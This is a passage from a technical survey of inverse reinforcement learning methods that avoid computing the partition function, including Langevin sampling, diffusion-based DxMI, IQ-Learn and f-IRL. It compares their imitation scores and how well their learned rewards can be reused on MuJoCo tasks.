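Whether this bias is worse than the variance of the weights depends on the lag. In the earlier example of 100 Gaussian steps, if the policy is off by 0.3 standard deviations per step, plain averages are off by 0.3, however many runs the program collects. Weighted averages converge to the right answer, but they need about 90 runs to begin to be useful. In the control tasks of Ghanem and colleagues, ML-IRL and guided cost learning had similar scores, so the weights made little difference there.

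ML-IRL needs continued access to the environment, because every reward update requires a fresh run. Zeng and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

### Langevin sampling

A program that knows the dynamics can sample from the model without training a policy. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, start from some list of controls u for the whole trajectory and repeatedly apply

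u ← u − (δ²/2) · dC/du + δ · z,

where C is the learned cost, δ the step size and z fresh Gaussian noise. The first change moves the controls toward lower cost, and the noise keeps them from settling at the minimum. With small steps and enough repetitions, this procedure, called Langevin dynamics, produces samples from p_θ. It never uses Z, because log Z is the same for all controls and its derivative with respect to u is zero. The cost gradient is then a difference of plain averages.

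The derivative dC/du has to account for how each control affects all later states, so the dynamics must be known, deterministic and differentiable. These requirements are reasonable for a car, whose motion follows a simple formula, but not for a peg pressed against a table.

Xu, Xie and colleagues tested the method on recorded highway driving. After three seconds, its predicted positions were off by 0.64 meters on average, compared with 0.98 for adversarial imitation and 0.99 for Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation. On a busier Californian highway, the errors after four seconds were 1.86, 2.36 and 4.53 meters, respectively. Using a neural network as the cost function reduced the three-second error to 0.57 meters. However, the cost functions used ten hand-designed features that the adversarial baseline did not have, including the distance to a goal point. Removing the noise, so that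 the method simply searches for the lowest-cost trajectory, raised the three-second error only to 0.66 meters. Much of the advantage may therefore come from planning with known dynamics and good features.

The 64 Langevin steps used in these tests may also be too few to reach the model's distribution. For a single control with cost u²/2 and a start at zero, 64 steps produce 93 percent of the correct variance if the step size δ is 0.2, but only 47 percent if it is 0.1, and the paper mentions both values. Langevin chains can also miss routes. In the earlier example with routes centered at −5 and +5, the density halfway between them is about 130,000 times lower than at either peak, so a chain that starts near one route will rarely reach the other.

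Langevin sampling takes fewer steps from a better starting point. When Xu, Xie and colleagues trained a network to propose the initial controls, eight Langevin steps gave the same error as 32 steps without the network. The network resembles the policy in guided cost learning, but there is no need to compute its density, because the Langevin steps correct its proposals.

### A diffusion model as the sampler

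The closest successor to guided cost learning in structure comes from image generation. Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, train an energy function E(x), which plays the role of the cost, together with a diffusion model, which plays the role of the policy. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it into an image over several steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. Their method, DxMI, solves

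min over E, max over π: KL(p||p_E) − KL(π||p_E),

where p is the distribution of real images, π that of the generated ones, and p_E the model proportional to exp(−E/λ), with λ a constant that sets the weight of entropy. Both divergences contain log Z, which cancels. The energy update lowers the average energy of real images and raises that of generated ones, with a penalty on squared energies to keep the values bounded.

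Importance weights would be impractical here. Each refinement step has a known Gaussian density, but many sequences of steps lead to the same final image, and its density is an integral over all of them. The sampler's entropy is hard to compute for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound on KL(π||p_E) that uses only the densities of single steps:

average of E(x_T) + λ Σ log π(x_{t+1}|x_t) + λ Σ ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖²/(2s_t²).

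The first term is the energy of the final image x_T, the second rewards randomness at each step, and the third penalizes large steps using constants s_t that the program adjusts during training. A learned value function estimates the remaining cost from each intermediate image, so the program can improve one step at a time.

Their experiments distinguish the quality of the sampler from the quality of the energy, just as one would distinguish a good policy from a reusable cost function. One test used data from eight Gaussian clusters in a plane.

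| Entropy weight λ | Distance between samples and data (lower is better) | Energy's ability to tell data from noise (at most about 0.906) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.898 |
| 1 | 1.030 | 0.842 |

Without the entropy term, the samples were almost as good but the energy was much worse, and the same was true for images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ten-step samples had an error score of 3.19 with the term and 3.77 without it, compared with 3.21 for the original 1,000-step model. When Yoon and colleagues used the energy to detect defective objects in photographs, removing the term reduced the detection score from 97.0 to 67.9, where chance is 50. They explain that a sampler without the term stays in the regions of lowest energy, so nothing corrects the energy elsewhere.

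Detecting defects does test whether the learned energy can be reused, since the training images contained none. It is still an easier test than training a new robot policy on the energy, because policy optimization would search for inputs that are wrongly scored as good.

### Many small normalizers in place of Z

The recursion for the maximum causal entropy model replaces Z with one small normalizer per state,

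Z_s = Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions, with V(s) = log Z_s.

Computing Q from a reward means solving the control problem. The other direction is easy, because rearranging the recursion, also called the soft Bellman equation, gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · average of V(s′).

If a program learns Q instead of r, it can compute the policy with a small sum over actions and the reward with a subtraction. For example, with no discounting, if an action has a Q-value of −0.69 and leads to a junction with V = 0.31, its reward is −0.69 − 0.31 = −1.00. On the Pittsburgh road map, each sum has only about three terms.

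Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to remove the alternation between reward and policy. They maximize a single objective over Q:

E_expert[r_Q − r_Q²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s_0)],

where r_Q is the reward implied by Q, α sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards, and s_0 is the starting state. The expert average gives later steps less weight. The objective is concave in Q, so if Q can be any function, there are no inferior local optima.

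We can see what the method learns by rewriting the last term. Along the expert's trajectories, (1 − γ) · E[V(s_0)] equals the average of V(s) − γV(s′), because the intermediate values cancel. Substituting this gives

E_expert[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − E_expert[r_Q²]/(4α).

The first part is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions, which behavioral cloning also maximizes. The dynamics affect only the penalty. Behavioral cloning leaves one number per state undetermined, and the penalty sets that number by keeping rewards small, so the learned rewards may not match what the expert wants.

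This works very well for obtaining a policy. The rewritten objective needs only expert data, and one demonstration was enough to match the expert on Acrobot, a simulated swinging arm, without any access to the environment. Garg and colleagues report that, with environment access and one demonstration, the method reached 93 to 100 percent of the expert's score on five simulated robots. With continuous actions, Z_s is again an integral that a trained policy has to approximate, but for the peg-insertion arm the integral would cover seven torques instead of 700.

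On Hopper, the learned rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues warn that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in other environments.

### A classifier and a linear equation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates imitation from reward recovery completely. Its first step trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. As in the analysis by Cao and colleagues, log π(a|s) is then a reward that explains the behavior perfectly but only restates the policy. The second step selects a more meaningful reward using a rule supplied by the user,

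Σ μ(a|s) · r(s, a) = g(s) in every state,

where μ assigns a weight to each action and g(s) is a known number. For example, the rule may say that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. The reward follows from

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ · average of Σ μ(a′|s′) · Q(s′, a′),

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) · Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The first equation is linear in Q, so ordinary regression, repeated a few times, can solve it.

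In RiskyPath with a trap of −3, the expert takes the shortcut 12 percent of the time. The expert has no choices left after reaching the goal or the trap, so the rule has to supply their rewards, 1 and −3. Suppose it also assigns a reward of zero to stepping onto the safe route. The log odds of the shortcut are about −2, and its average outcome is 2 worse than that of the safe route. This difference fully explains the odds, so the method correctly returns a reward of zero for stepping onto the shortcut. The method handles the coin toss without the optimism of the trajectory model, but it requires the user to provide one number for every state.

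The data must also include the relevant actions. When the expert almost never takes an action, small errors in its estimated probability become large errors in the logarithm. In simulations, the paper compared the method with DeepPQR, which relies on a single reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, it was 0.60, against 0.70 for DeepPQR. Both methods took their policy from AIRL and discarded AIRL's reward.

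A second data set can supply the missing numbers. In a test with 20 actions, adding separate records of states and outcomes, without actions, cut the error from 0.44 to 0.21. The paper also proves that log π ranks policies correctly in the original environment, so comparing them there doesn't require the exact reward. The exact reward matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change.

### Matching where the expert goes

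*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the likelihood of trajectories with a comparison of states. It looks for a state-only reward whose optimal policy visits each state as often as the expert does. Let ρ_E(s) and ρ_θ(s) be the shares of time that the expert and the model spend in state s. In the maximum-entropy model, the derivative of any average with respect to θ is a covariance with the derivative of the total reward R_θ(τ). For trajectories of T steps, this gives

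d KL(ρ_E||ρ_θ)/dθ = −(1/T) · Cov[Σ ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t), dR_θ(τ)/dθ].

A descent step raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the model does. Log Z drops out because the gradient is a covariance, which subtracts the mean. But estimating the covariance still requires trajectories sampled from the current model, so a policy that lags behind the reward biases this estimate too. The method also has to estimate the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the model's in each state.

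This approach doesn't need the expert's actions. It can even work without demonstrations if an engineer specifies how much time the robot should spend in each state. But it loses information about how the expert moves between states. As *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out, two different policies can match in how often they visit each state. For example, a robot that circles a track clockwise spends the same share of time on each segment as one that circles it counterclockwise. Unless the state includes the direction of travel, the method cannot distinguish the two.

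### Choosing between goals

Z also matters when a program has to decide which of several known rewards explains a demonstration. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, assume that the expert wants to reach a single goal state g. The probability of each goal, given a demonstration τ, is proportional to

p(g) · exp(total reward of τ under g − log Z_g).

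Suppose a demonstration earns a reward of 3 under goal A and 2 under goal B. Most trajectories do well on A, so log Z is 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the demonstration makes B 2.7 times as likely as A, whereas comparing rewards alone would favor A by the same factor. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method misidentifies the expert's policy because it ignores the log Z correction.

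Training a network to infer the goal from a trajectory avoids computing Z_g. The agent practices reaching goals it sets for itself, without rewards or demonstrations. It can then imitate a single demonstration without further training, and did so better than earlier methods on standard control tasks. Because the method allows only one goal state, it can't represent preferences about how to get there, such as keeping a cup upright, unless the designer extends the state to include them.

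### Imitation and reuse compared

Zeng and colleagues tested several of these methods with one demonstration per task. The table shows scores as a percentage of the expert's score and also includes the results Garg and colleagues reported for their own method.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 78 | 65 | 21 | 19 | 56 |
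| f-IRL | 86 | 86 | 84 | 77 | 98 |
| IQ-Learn, in Zeng and colleagues | 83 | 82 | 74 | 74 | 98 |
| IQ-Learn, in Garg and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| ML-IRL, state-only reward | 86 | 88 | 82 | 79 | 101 |
| ML-IRL, reward on states and actions | 87 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 98 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that ML-IRL outperforms the other methods, but the two rows for IQ-Learn cast doubt on this. They found IQ-Learn's training unstable and copied its Ant and Humanoid scores from the original paper. The expert in that paper scored 4,700 on Ant, while theirs scored 5,926, so the same result looks much worse in their comparison. Scores for adversarial imitation also differ widely between the two papers, at 21 and 76 percent on Walker and 56 and 4 percent on Humanoid. Differences in implementation seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

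The reuse test, which gives a clearer result, uses the Ant with two disabled front legs from the AIRL experiments. In one version, a new policy trains on the damaged Ant with a reward learned on the intact one. In the other, the whole method runs again on the damaged Ant, using demonstrations from the intact one.

| Method | Reused reward | Whole method run again |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL, state-only reward | 188 | 222 |
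| f-IRL | 156 | 189 |
| AIRL | 130 | −5 |
| IQ-Learn | −1 | −12 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored 320. AIRL's 130 is the same score Fu and colleagues published in 2017, so it probably comes from their paper and not from a new run. Garg and colleagues had warned of IQ-Learn's failure, which shows that a method can imitate an expert almost perfectly and still learn a reward that is useless after the dynamics change.

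The best reused reward recovered only 59 percent of the true reward's score. For both ML-IRL and f-IRL, rerunning the whole method worked better than reusing the reward, and Finn and colleagues had found the same with the cups and almonds.
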